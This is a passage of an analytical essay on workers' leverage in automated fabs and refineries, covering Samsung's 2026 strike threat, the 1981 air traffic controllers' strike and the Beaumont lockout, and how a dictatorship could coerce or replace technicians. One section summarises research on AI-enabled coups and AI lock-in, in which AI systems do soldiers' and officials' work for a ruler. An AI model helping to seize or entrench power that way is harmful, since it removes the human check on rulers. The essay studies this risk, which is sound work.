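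On 23 April union members rallied at Samsung's plant in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, and many then skipped the night shift. The union said output on that shift fell by 58 per cent in contract chipmaking, where Samsung makes chips designed by other companies, and by 18 per cent in memory chips. Samsung declined to comment, Jin reported for Reuters.

The figures measure how many wafers moved through the lines that night, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026). They don't count finished chips. Processing of a wafer left overnight could usually resume the next day, although some wafers spoil if left too long between steps.

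Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* reports that output fell by 3 to 33 per cent on individual memory lines and by 43 to 74 per cent on individual contract lines. According to the newspaper, memory output fell less because memory lines make large quantities of a few standard products and need little attention once they are stable. Contract lines handle dozens or hundreds of designs at once, and skilled people have to step in at many points.

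This fits the idea that automation weakens workers most where the work is standard. But nobody has published how many people were missing from each line, and the contract lines may have had more absences that night.

The figures are also weak evidence about maintainers in particular, because operators and process engineers could skip the shift too. The closest thing to a separate estimate comes from an engineer cited by TrendForce, who expected machines to drop out of use gradually as staffing fell and thought that inadequate equipment management alone could cut memory output by 10 to 20 per cent. That is one person's guess. Still, the output lost in a single missed shift mostly reflects work that a line needs every hour, whereas missed maintenance might take days or weeks to affect output.

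### Forecasts of the damage

The unions planned an 18-day strike, from 21 May to 7 June. Forecasts of its cost differed by a factor of about 100.

| Who made the forecast | What it covers | Won | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry observers | Quarterly revenue lost if memory production slows by 5% | Under 1 trillion | Under $0.7 billion |
| JPMorgan | Revenue lost over 18 days | More than 4 trillion | More than $2.7 billion |
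| Kwon Seok-joon, an engineering professor | Direct losses over 18 days | 10–17 trillion | $7–11 billion |
| The union | Total damage | 20–30 trillion | $13–20 billion |
| JPMorgan, upper figure | Total, including higher labour costs | 43 trillion | $28 billion |
| Industry estimates | A complete shutdown | 30–100 trillion | $20–66 billion |

TrendForce's *Samsung Strike Seen Contained on Revenue Impact* (2026) gives the lowest forecast of the loss. The observers it cites reasoned that a real shutdown would need close coordination across sites, shifts and jobs. Some also thought that a shortage would raise chip prices and make up for part of the lost output. But the forecast compares the loss with quarterly sales of about 23 trillion won, which is hard to reconcile with Samsung's expected operating profit of 300 trillion won for the year.

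The larger forecasts need even more care. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike* reports JPMorgan's upper figure of 43 trillion won, which includes the cost of paying workers more. Gioino writes that meeting the union's demands in full would reduce the year's operating profit by 7 to 12 per cent, or 21 to 36 trillion won on a profit of 300 trillion. About half or more of the 43 trillion would therefore be the cost of meeting the demands rather than strike damage. Both sides also had a reason to predict disaster, since the union wanted to look strong and Samsung wanted a court to restrict the strike.

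JPMorgan's estimate of lost revenue is probably the most useful, because it covers only the stoppage. Four trillion won over 18 days is about $150 million a day, or $12 million for each of Samsung's 12 production lines. That is close to the $10 million a day assumed for the invented fab.

The threat also cost Samsung money before anyone left. Halting a fab mid-production can ruin wafers that cost about $20,000 each. Six days before the strike date, Samsung was reportedly already feeding fewer new wafers into its lines and putting lithography, etching and cleaning machines on standby. It prioritised its most valuable products, including the high-bandwidth memory used in AI systems. An analyst at KB Securities expected restarting and stabilising the lines after a strike to take another two to three weeks, so output could have been reduced for six weeks or more.

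Winding down early made the threat expensive for Samsung, but it also left fewer wafers in the machines to be lost if workers walked out.

### The court order

Samsung had applied for an injunction on 16 April, a week before the rally, according to Kabar's *Court partially accepts Samsung Electronics' injunction request against union strike* (2026). The Suwon District Court granted part of the request on 18 May, three days before the strike was due to start.

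Asia Business Daily's *Court Partially Grants Samsung Electronics' Injunction to Prohibit Industrial Action* reports that the court ruled the plants' disaster-prevention, exhaust and drainage systems were safety facilities, which the unions had to keep running normally. The court also classed preventing damage to equipment and contamination of wafers as "security work", which Korean labour law requires workers to continue during a dispute. Staffing for all these tasks had to stay at its usual level. A union that disobeyed would owe Samsung 100 million won, about $66,000, for each day, and its leaders would owe 10 million won each. The court barred the largest union from occupying the plants, but it refused to stop the unions from urging people to join the strike.

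The court therefore accepted that some maintenance work was indispensable, and for that reason restricted workers' right to withhold it. Technicians had to keep working if their absence might release toxic gas, damage machines or ruin wafers, while operators whose absence only reduced output could still strike. In the simple account, workers' leverage depends on how much damage a walkout would do, how long it would take to replace them and how likely they are to walk out. Very high damage would normally help workers, but here it gave the court a reason to forbid the most damaging kind of walkout.

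The court order did not specify how many people had to keep working. Samsung wanted about 7,000, or 8.9 per cent of its roughly 78,000 chip employees, according to Kim (2026), in *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*. The court defined normal staffing as the level on ordinary weekdays or on weekends and holidays, and the union concluded that it could use the smaller weekend crew. Lawyers interviewed for Financial News' *Although Samsung Electronics Won the Ruling, the Fire Still Smolders* (2026) disagreed. One thought the order effectively banned the strike, and a former judge warned that the union would be liable if it sent 6,900 people and an accident followed.

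People could also dispute how the order applied to individual tasks. For example, cleaning a vacuum chamber on schedule protects the machine and also keeps output up, so a technician might have claimed the right to postpone it.

Samsung told the court that it couldn't safely do without a particular group of 7,000 workers. Nearly as many people, 6,540, struck across the chip division in 2024 without any reported disruption. If both figures are roughly right, which jobs strikers leave matters far more than how many people strike.

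The daily fine was a weak deterrent by comparison. If two unions had disobeyed for all 18 days, they would have owed 3.6 billion won, less than a thousandth of the revenue JPMorgan expected Samsung to lose. A new law had also reduced unions' liability for strike damage. But leaders who occupied the plant could have faced criminal charges, and the government could have ordered emergency arbitration, which suspends a strike for 30 days.

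### The settlement

More than 43,000 people had signed up to strike at Samsung by 14 May. On 20 May the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, began mediating in person at about four in the afternoon. The unions suspended the strike at around 10.30 that evening, about 90 minutes before it was due to start, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*.

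Samsung agreed to set up a bonus fund for the chip division worth 10.5 per cent of "business performance", with no cap on individual payments. In *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, Saleem describes the fund as 10.5 per cent of operating profit. Samsung pays the bonus only if profit exceeds 200 trillion won in each year from 2026 to 2028, and 100 trillion won in each year from 2029 to 2035.

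Before the deal, management had offered 10 per cent with a cap. The deal added half a percentage point, but removing the cap, which had limited bonuses to half of base salary, mattered more. Under the agreement, a memory worker earning 100 million won a year could receive up to 600 million won, or about $400,000, in bonuses for 2026. Financial News' *Path opened for bonuses of up to 600 million won* (2026) reports that members approved the deal by 73.7 per cent.

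| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 6,540 strikers by the union's count | More than 43,000 people signed up |
| Chip market | Recovering from a slump | Severe shortage of memory |
| Reported effect on output | None | Large falls on one shift, then a wind-down |
| Length of strike | 25 days, with shrinking numbers | None after the April night |
| Result | Members drifted back to work | Uncapped bonuses from a share of profit |

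The settlement is limited evidence that workers in automated fabs have great leverage, because other factors contributed to it. A shortage made each lost day expensive and gave Samsung plenty of money to share. The government wanted to prevent a strike at a company that is hugely important to South Korea's economy and stock market. The union also represented far more people than just maintainers. Because the long strike never took place, nobody knows how well Samsung could have run its fabs with managers, equipment makers' engineers and the staff the court had ordered to stay.

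Competition for workers may explain much of the amount Samsung's workers got. Forecasts for SK Hynix, Samsung's main rival, implied average bonuses of more than $460,000 per worker for 2026, and Samsung's union leader said that about 200 employees had moved there in four months. Samsung's best-paid group got roughly what SK Hynix was already due to pay. Samsung might have had to offer something similar to keep its staff even without a strike threat.

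How the bonuses were divided also suggests that profit mattered more than the ability to disrupt production. Output fell much more in contract chipmaking than in memory on the April night, but only the memory business was profitable. Some contract chipmaking workers could expect only about 200 million won, a third of the top memory bonus. Workers' shares also depend on how a union and an employer divide the money, so the most disruptive workers don't necessarily get the most.

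That split soon weakened the union. Employees in the division that makes phones and appliances were due only 6 million won in shares on top of their existing bonus, a hundredth of the top memory payment. About 18,000 people quit the largest union, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026), and it reportedly lost its majority status in June. By November, workers were forming a sixth union at Samsung, according to labour officials cited in The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026). The fabs needed their workers as much as before, but those workers now found it harder to act together.

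### Plans for fabs without people

After the settlement, some reporters presented Samsung's automation plans as a response to the union. Saleem's headline says the company is betting on unmanned fabs to break the union's leverage. TechNews' Chinese headline, *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026), says strikes will no longer have Samsung by the throat. Samsung does not seem to have stated this as its reason.

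By May 2024, before the first large strike, Asia Times was citing Korean press reports that Samsung wanted chip factories without human labour by 2030. The 2026 dispute may have made this plan more urgent, but it can't have been the original reason for it.

Samsung's own announcements are more cautious than the press reports. On 1 March 2026, seven weeks before the rally, Samsung (2026) said it would turn all its factories into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. It planned to use AI for predictive maintenance and repair, and to introduce robots to run production lines and manage facilities. It did not mention unmanned fabs or the union in the announcement. Later that month, a senior executive in the chip division presented the idea of an "autonomous fab" in which robots inspect equipment, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026).

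The target of completely unmanned fabs by 2030 comes from press reports. One of them, *삼성전자, 소부장 협력사와 데이터 공유 생태계 만든다* (박, 2026), describes a platform through which Samsung shares some of its production data with more than 60 suppliers, most of them equipment makers. Samsung used to keep such data to itself for security reasons. Saleem explains that a supplier can now diagnose a faulty machine from the data without sending a technician to the fab. This may matter to Samsung's own maintainers sooner than robots do, because it gives the company another source of expert diagnosis during a strike, although someone on site would still have to do the repair.

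The robots are at an earlier stage. In *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, Wang (2026) reported in September that Samsung had formed a team to develop and deploy robots in its fabs, with preventive maintenance as the expected first target. In *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, 이 (2026) cites industry sources who said Samsung would choose partner companies by the end of 2026, test the technology in 2027 and start using robots on its production lines in 2028. TMTPost's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署* cites industry insiders who say the first stages of chipmaking are already about 90 per cent automated and the later stages about 80 per cent. People still replace parts and maintain the machines.

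Starting in 2028 falls far short of having fabs without people in 2030, and the wider industry expects automating maintenance to take longer. In a survey of 79 representatives of companies including Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix, the average estimate for automating preventive maintenance was 8.23 years, and about half said ten, according to Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. Counted from the release of the resulting white paper in April 2026, the average would be about 2034.

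Shim, in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation*, says the main obstacles to automating maintenance are incompatible designs rather than technological limits. Most machines were designed for human hands, each maker labels its data differently, and more than 97 per cent of parts handling is unsuitable for robots. A robot that can change a seal on one machine may therefore be useless on the next. SEMI is a trade association that sets industry standards, so it has an interest in presenting them as the solution. But the parts problem is real, since even a very capable robot can't finish a repair alone if a person has to unpack and bring every component.

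Chipmakers and suppliers have started to work on shared standards for robots. SEMI's Japanese branch has set up a group on how maintenance robots should communicate (Hirabara, *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters*). In November 2026, reports appeared that Samsung, SK Hynix and the American memory maker Micron were developing a common way to charge fab robots. Chen's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (2026) presents this as groundwork for unmanned manufacturing, but EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026) describes only talks between working-level staff, with no approved specification or schedule. A shared charger would make robots cheaper to run, but it wouldn't help them do maintenance tasks such as opening a vacuum chamber.

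If robots take over preventive maintenance first, the remaining technicians could become harder to replace for a while, like the accounting clerks who kept the harder part of their job. But Samsung would also need fewer substitutes during a walkout, because robots would keep doing the scheduled work. The outcome would depend on whether the suppliers could handle the remaining faults through remote diagnosis.

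Samsung's bonus fund depends on profit, not on how many people share it, so replacing a technician with a robot would save a salary without reducing the fund. That weakens the idea that Samsung is automating to escape the bonuses, though it could still want to be less vulnerable to the next strike. By July, unions at other South Korean companies were demanding protection against AI as well as a share of profits, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

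### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

Unlike Samsung, which never had to run its fabs without most of its workers, the US government had to run its air traffic system without most of its controllers. On 3 August 1981 nearly 13,000 controllers went on strike over pay, hours and working conditions, although federal law prohibited it. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. About 1,300 did, and Reagan dismissed the remaining 11,345.

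The controllers seemed to be in a very strong position because they guided every airliner in the country, a mistake could kill hundreds of people, and training a replacement took about three years. The government should have had to negotiate, by the same reasoning that gives the last experts in a fab leverage.

But it had prepared for a strike. About 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who hadn't joined and 900 military controllers took over the work. They were about a third the size of the normal workforce, yet within days airlines were flying about 70 to 80 per cent of their usual schedules.

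Spare skilled staff made this possible. Most supervisors were former controllers and could go back to a radar screen without long training. The substitutes also worked very long weeks. New written procedures made the job easier. The government cut flights at the busiest airports, held aircraft on the ground until there was room for them and spaced them further apart in the air. These procedures let a small number of trained people handle most of the traffic, but they wouldn't have let an untrained person do the job.

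The substitutes coped well enough to defeat the strike. The controllers' union lost its legal right to represent them in October 1981, and the dismissed strikers couldn't return to their old jobs until President Bill Clinton lifted the ban in 1993. Officials had expected to rebuild the workforce in about two years, but it took closer to ten. Limits on flights at major airports continued well after the strike failed.

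An owner can therefore restore most of its output quickly and still lose a lot of money. Suppose the invented fab loses all its maintainers, and substitutes get it back to 75 per cent of normal output after three days. Output then rises steadily to 100 per cent over two years. At $10 million for each full day of lost output, the owner would lose about $940 million, compared with $600 million for a complete 60-day shutdown followed by normal production.

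The government was willing to accept a slow recovery partly because airlines and passengers bore much of the cost. A chipmaker would bear its own losses, so it might settle earlier. A government can also decide for political reasons that defeating the workers is worth the expense, and Reagan's decision to do so was popular with many voters.

### The lockout at Beaumont

On 1 May 2021, ExxonMobil locked out about 650 workers at its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, and the lubricants plant beside it during negotiations over a new contract. The company said it wanted to avoid the disruption of a sudden strike. The two sides disagreed mainly about seniority and job security, and ExxonMobil wanted more freedom to decide who did which job.

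Refineries, like fabs, run day and night with a few people supervising a lot of equipment, and mistakes in both can be dangerous and expensive. The Beaumont refinery could process about 370,000 barrels of oil a day. ExxonMobil kept it running throughout the ten-month lockout with managers, other salaried staff and temporary workers.

Preparation was again important. The company had begun training substitutes before the lockout, and it chose the day they took over. Some of its salaried staff already knew the refinery or similar plants, and they had detailed operating procedures to follow. Contractors presumably kept doing much of the heavier maintenance, as they do at many petrochemical plants. It is hard to tell how much procedures and experience each contributed to the success, because the company had both.

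The cost of the lockout to ExxonMobil doesn't seem to be public. The company probably paid for training, overtime and temporary staff, and postponed other work that its salaried employees would have done. The workers lost ten months of normal wages, and some of them tried to remove the union during the lockout. In February 2022 members voted to accept the company's offer, which gave ExxonMobil most of the changes it wanted, and they started returning to work in March.

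ExxonMobil didn't need AI guidance to replace its skilled workers at Beaumont, though it still needed people to run the refinery. A chipmaker with enough trained managers and help from its equipment suppliers might be able to do the same today, at least for routine work. Guidance would matter most where trained people are scarce, as they may be in a fab with machines from dozens of manufacturers. It would also shorten the preparation, which took ExxonMobil months.

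Neither American case shows whether replacement workers could do the rarest repairs. Air traffic controllers and refinery operators do their demanding work every day, so the former controllers and experienced managers who filled in had already practised most of it. Few of a fab's managers would have practised replacing a lithography machine's light source, so even a well-prepared owner would need the manufacturer's engineers to cross a picket line.

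## What changes when the employer is a regime that can coerce

ExxonMobil could lock out its refinery workers and Samsung could ask a court to restrict a strike, but neither company could imprison a technician for refusing to do a repair, as a dictatorship can. A dictatorship can also stop an expert from leaving the country, ignore the kind of labour law that saved the union at Delta, and accept losses that would ruin a company. These powers don't make hard repairs any easier, but they give the ruler more ways to get people to do them.

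### Why rulers need people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policy and a large workforce to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler falls. The paper argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing all these jobs for whoever controls it. It recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, but a ruler who controls the training could omit this safeguard.

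Software alone could do the work of a censor or an intelligence analyst, but it couldn't replace a failed pump. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years by storing those goals as digital data, correcting any errors, keeping copies in many places and moving to new hardware when the old wears out. They are discussing AI that can do whatever human workers do, and that could therefore maintain its own hardware. Until such AI exists, a regime that enforces its rules with AI will still need maintenance workers.

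East Germany's secret police had about one collaborator for every 80 to 160 inhabitants, including part-time informers. A regime that used AI instead would need far fewer people, but it would depend heavily on the ones who kept its data centers running.

Even so, those maintainers might have less leverage over the ruler than over a company, because staying in power may take much less computing than running an economy. Suppose a regime's security systems use 5 per cent of its computing, and 10 per cent of the remaining capacity fails each month after the maintainers walk out. The regime could keep its security systems running for more than two years by switching off everything else. A cooling or power fault could shut down a data hall much sooner, but a few loyal technicians might be enough to look after the most important halls. The strike would still do enormous economic damage, so the ruler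 might well settle, but would have plenty of time to look for alternatives.

### Surveillance and protest in China

The best evidence on how monitoring helps a dictatorship comes from China. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that dictators can't easily tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints, because both hide their views. Without that information, a dictator has to win people over with welfare and public services. Surveillance lets the dictator arrest the committed opponents and spend less on everyone else.

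Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that connects population databases to identity checks at hotels, stations and airports. If a blacklisted petitioner books a ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerts the local police. About 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared changes in county spending between the two groups from 1994 to 2007. Counties with the completed system spent 11.6 per cent more on public security than they otherwise would have, or 3.6 per cent more by a method that allows for each county's earlier spending. Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds on the effect.

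A second test used a later programme of street cameras, which began in 660 pilot counties and districts. These counties had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than the others. That is nearly double the average of 0.13, but it still means only one more recorded prisoner a year for every ten counties. By 2017 the difference had disappeared. The police may already have arrested most of the active opponents, or the remaining ones may have learned to hide, and Xu's data can't show which.

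Welfare spending also grew more slowly where the police had finished the first phase early, as the theory predicts. The main doubt is whether the early counties differed in some other way. Xu identified them from an award the ministry gave police departments for completing the system, and the departments that won it might have been more zealous anyway. But spending had followed similar trends in both groups before 2005, which makes such a difference less likely.

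*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition by matching police purchasing contracts with 9,267 incidents of unrest that an automated database had found in news reports from 2014 to 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter, along with more cameras. Police forces that had bought more of the AI later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

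Beraja and colleagues used the weather to check that the unrest caused the purchases. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local rain or thunder affects whether a prefecture has protests that day, but probably has little direct effect on what its police buy three months later. The estimate from weather-driven unrest was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. They also found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest in prefectures that had already built up more police AI. AI bought by other public bodies made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves had some effect.

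Both studies support the claim that monitoring strengthens a dictatorship, but they measure arrests, spending and public unrest. Neither shows whether the people arrested were hard to replace at work, or whether output fell without them. A technician who stopped volunteering ideas about a difficult fault wouldn't appear in either dataset. Facial recognition is most useful against people who gather in public, but only about a quarter of the incidents Beraja and colleagues counted were protests, and the rest were demands and threats. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes another example of facial recognition used against protesters, in which police identified people who had protested earlier through the Moscow metro's face-recognition payment system. That could deter a maintainer from attending a demonstration, but it wouldn't improve their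 work.

Monitoring can also protect a ruler from the people who enforce the rules. USIP's *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (2021) warns that digital tools give protesters fewer opportunities to persuade a regime's supporters to change sides. If AI did the enforcing, protesters might have hardly anyone left to persuade.

### Conscription

Companies get a plant running again mainly by replacing strikers or settling with them. A government can also force strikers back to work. In October 1910 the French government broke a national rail strike by calling up the strikers as army reservists, which put them under military discipline. In December 2010 Spanish air traffic controllers walked out, and much of the country's airspace closed. The government placed the controllers under military authority, and flights resumed within about a day.

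In the Spanish case, nobody could have trained new controllers in a day, but the government didn't need to because it could force the existing ones back to work. Coercion can therefore end a stoppage long before *T*, the replacement time, has passed, which weakens the position of workers who rely on being irreplaceable.

Coercion works best when somebody can check the result. A regime can see whether an air traffic controller guides the aircraft, but it may not notice if a conscripted diagnostician turns up on time, follows every instruction and never mentions that a pump sounds wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom's point that bonuses give people little reason to put effort into work nobody can measure applies to threats too. Some people will also take extreme risks to resist, as railway workers did when they sabotaged trains in German-occupied France.

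But prisoners have done demanding technical work. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he led the design of a successful bomber from a prison design office before his release in 1941. The authorities couldn't measure his effort, but they could see whether the aircraft flew. He could also hope for freedom as well as fear a labour camp. A ruler could tell whether a machine was running again, but not whether the repair should have been finished a week earlier.

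### Privilege, isolation and foreign technicians

A ruler can also treat experts very well. Xu argues that imprisoning committed opponents can be much cheaper for a regime than buying their support. But paying may be the better choice when nobody can replace the expert, because the ruler could lose the expert's work by imprisoning them, and even a large salary is tiny compared with the value of a chip factory's output.

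The Soviet Union combined privilege with isolation for the people who built its nuclear weapons. They lived in guarded closed cities that were left off public maps but had better housing and better-stocked shops than most places. Isolation keeps experts away from foreign employers and the state's political opponents, but housing them together also makes it easier for them to agree to act together. In 1998, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had fallen behind on wages, thousands of workers at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov briefly went on strike over pay.

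Foreign technicians have fewer ties to the regime's local opponents, and they have less need to rebel because they can go home if they are unhappy. But their own government may protect them or call them back. In 1933 the Soviet Union tried six British engineers for sabotage and spying. They worked for Metropolitan-Vickers, which supplied equipment for Soviet power stations. Britain banned most Soviet imports in response, and the two engineers sentenced to prison were free within months. In October 2022 the United States restricted its citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, and American equipment makers withdrew staff from some Chinese fabs.

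A ruler who relies on foreign technicians may therefore give leverage to a foreign government, which is likely to want policy changes rather than higher pay for technicians. But the American restrictions didn't stop China from making advanced chips. A ruler with enough warning could also record what the foreign technicians do on their visits.

### Loyal servants and competent ones

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model how a ruler chooses senior servants. A competent vizier is more useful than a mediocre one but also more dangerous to employ, because competence makes it easier to judge whether a plot against the ruler will succeed and so whether betrayal is worth the risk. Weak rulers, who have most to fear from plots, therefore tend to choose loyalty over competence. Rewards don't fully solve the problem, because a ruler can deliver them only by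 staying in power, so the promise of a generous pension is worth very little if the ruler seems likely to fall.

The model doesn't apply directly to maintainers, since skill with vacuum pumps doesn't help anyone judge whether a coup would succeed. But an expert maintainer knows when a stoppage would do the most harm and how to prolong it, so competence can still make a maintainer more dangerous to the regime.

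AI guidance could make it much cheaper for a ruler to choose loyal technicians over experts. Suppose a rare fault in the invented fab takes an expert two days to fix and a loyal but mediocre technician 20 days. At $10 million a day, choosing the loyal technician costs the ruler an extra $180 million each time the fault occurs. If AI guidance cuts the loyal technician's time to three days, the extra cost falls to $10 million, and even a fairly secure ruler might stop employing experts of doubtful loyalty. There is hardly any evidence that AI guidance can do this for rare faults, so a ruler who assumed it could would be taking a big risk.

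### What a false accusation costs

Better monitoring helps a company catch organisers, but it also lets the company pay lower wages, which makes dismissal less frightening. Organisers may therefore be no more deterred than before. If a ruler threatens them with prison instead, lower wages don't offset the deterrent effect of better detection, because prison is just as bad when wages are low.

False accusations don't weaken the deterrent much either. In the earlier example, most of the flagged technicians were innocent, but sabotage still raised a technician's risk of punishment from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. A ruler who doesn't care about justice may still hold back to avoid losing useful technicians who are innocent.

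Let *g* be the chance that an accused person is guilty, *S* the harm that a guilty person would go on to do, and *R* the cost of losing the person's work. Such a ruler gains from punishing the accused when

*g* × *S* > *R*

or when *g* is greater than *R*/*S*. Suppose a saboteur would cause $5 million of damage. The table shows how sure the ruler has to be before punishment pays.

| Accused person | Cost of losing them | Chance of guilt needed |
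|---|---|---|
| Technician whom a guided newcomer can replace | $0.1 million | 2% |
| Experienced technician in a plant without AI guidance | $1 million | 20% |
| The only person who can fix a rare fault | $36 million a year | Punishment doesn't pay even if guilt is certain |

An alarm from the monitoring system in the example is right about 8 per cent of the time. That is enough for the ruler to punish the replaceable technician but not the experienced one. AI guidance can therefore make harsh monitoring worthwhile without making it more accurate. Better monitoring can have the same effect. If a second, independent check raised the chance of guilt to about 89 per cent, that would be enough for the ruler to punish the experienced technician too.

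Being the only person who can fix a rare fault protects a worker from punishment but not from surveillance. The ruler might put a guard beside that worker and start looking for a replacement.

The formula also treats each arrest separately. After several arrests, the remaining technicians may hide faults or refuse to attempt any repair that could go wrong, because an honest mistake now looks like sabotage. The resulting losses could easily exceed the damage done by a few saboteurs.

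Soviet history fits this account fairly well. In 1928 a court convicted dozens of coal-industry engineers and managers of sabotage, largely on forced confessions, and five of them were shot. Arrests of engineers spread to other industries. But rapid industrialisation needed more engineers than the country had, and in June 1931 Stalin condemned the habit of treating every engineer trained under the old regime as a criminal. By the time mass arrests returned in 1937, Soviet institutes had trained many more engineers, which made people easier to replace, although this was probably a small part of the reason for terror on that scale.

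### A few indispensable experts

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explains why small groups often act together when large ones don't. If a group wins something that all its members share, each member benefits whether or not they helped, so each would rather let others take the risk. But in a small group, one member's share may be large enough to justify taking the risk alone.

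Suppose technicians could win a concession worth $24 million in total, shared equally. Whoever leads the refusal takes a personal risk, which they consider as bad as losing $1 million in a company and $5 million in a dictatorship.

| Size of group | Each member's share | Worth leading in a company? | Worth leading in a dictatorship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $12 million | Yes | Yes |
| 12 | $2 million | Yes | No |
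| 1,200 | $20,000 | No | No |

Larger groups can still act if members share the risk or punish those who don't join, as unions often do. Olson called such private rewards and penalties "selective incentives." A dictatorship can break up a union more easily than it can prevent an informal understanding between two colleagues.

But having so few experts also helps the ruler. Watching two people around the clock takes little effort, and paying each of them $12 million would cost about as much as two and a half days' lost production. The ruler can also pay one of them to report on the other. Both sides can use selective incentives, but the ruler can spend much more on them.

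### Pay and policy

A strike over pay is mostly a question of money for a company, and it can be for a dictator too. But a dictator who grants free elections could lose power or even their life, so some would let every fab in the country stand idle rather than agree to them.

Experts also have less personal reason to demand a change in policy, because they would take most of the risk while the benefits of releasing political prisoners or ending censorship would go mainly to other people. A ruler can exploit this by offering them money instead. Experts with strong convictions may refuse it, so a ruler would try to avoid training such people.

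Oil workers have twice tested how much a strike can do against a government. Iranian oil workers went on strike in the autumn of 1978. Their demands included the release of political prisoners and an end to martial law. Output fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. Soldiers and threats brought many strikers back to work in November, but they walked out again in December. The shah left the country in January 1979, and his government fell in February after the army declared itself neutral.

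In December 2002, managers, engineers and workers at Venezuela's state oil company joined a general strike intended to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Oil output fell to a small fraction of its usual level. Chávez dismissed about 18,000 people, nearly half the company's workforce, and restarted production with the remaining staff, retired workers and soldiers. Much of the output returned within months, and Chávez remained president until his death in 2013, although the loss of experienced people probably contributed to the industry's long decline.

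His government later punished opponents far beyond the oil industry. In 2004 it identified several million voters who had tried to remove him and circulated their names throughout the bureaucracy. Research that Xu cites found that these voters' earnings fell by 5 per cent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Unlike a company, a state can continue to punish dismissed workers after they find another job.

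The strikers had great leverage over output in both countries. In Iran, huge protests had already weakened the government and the army eventually stopped defending it, whereas in Venezuela the army and much of the population stayed with Chávez. If this difference mattered as much as it seems to have, maintainers could probably change a regime's policy only alongside many other people. An AI-enforced regime would be more like Venezuela, because its enforcers would keep defending it unless the maintainers could shut them down.

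### Weeks and decades

Strikes usually last weeks or months, because strikers run out of money before a state does. But a regime that wants to last for decades also has to replace its experts as they grow old. If it needs 12 diagnosticians and each works for 30 years, it has to train a new one every two and a half years, or 20 over half a century. It can choose 25-year-olds who seem loyal, but it can't be sure they will still be loyal at 50.

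Veterans also have to be willing to teach them. A veteran under a dictatorship could hold back as much as the French tobacco mechanics did, with little risk, since nobody can prove what a teacher left out. But like a disguised slowdown, this wins no concession unless the veteran admits to it, and admitting it could be fatal. Holding back could leave the regime with worse experts without giving anyone a say in what the regime does.

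A ruler can get around veteran workers who are reluctant to teach. Cameras and sensors can record 30 years of repairs even if the veteran explains none of them, and the ruler can pay teachers according to how well their students repair machines with deliberately planted faults.

Robots could greatly reduce the succession problem. If they could do even the rarest repairs within 20 years, the regime in the example would have to train eight new diagnosticians instead of 20, and none of the eight would have reached 50.
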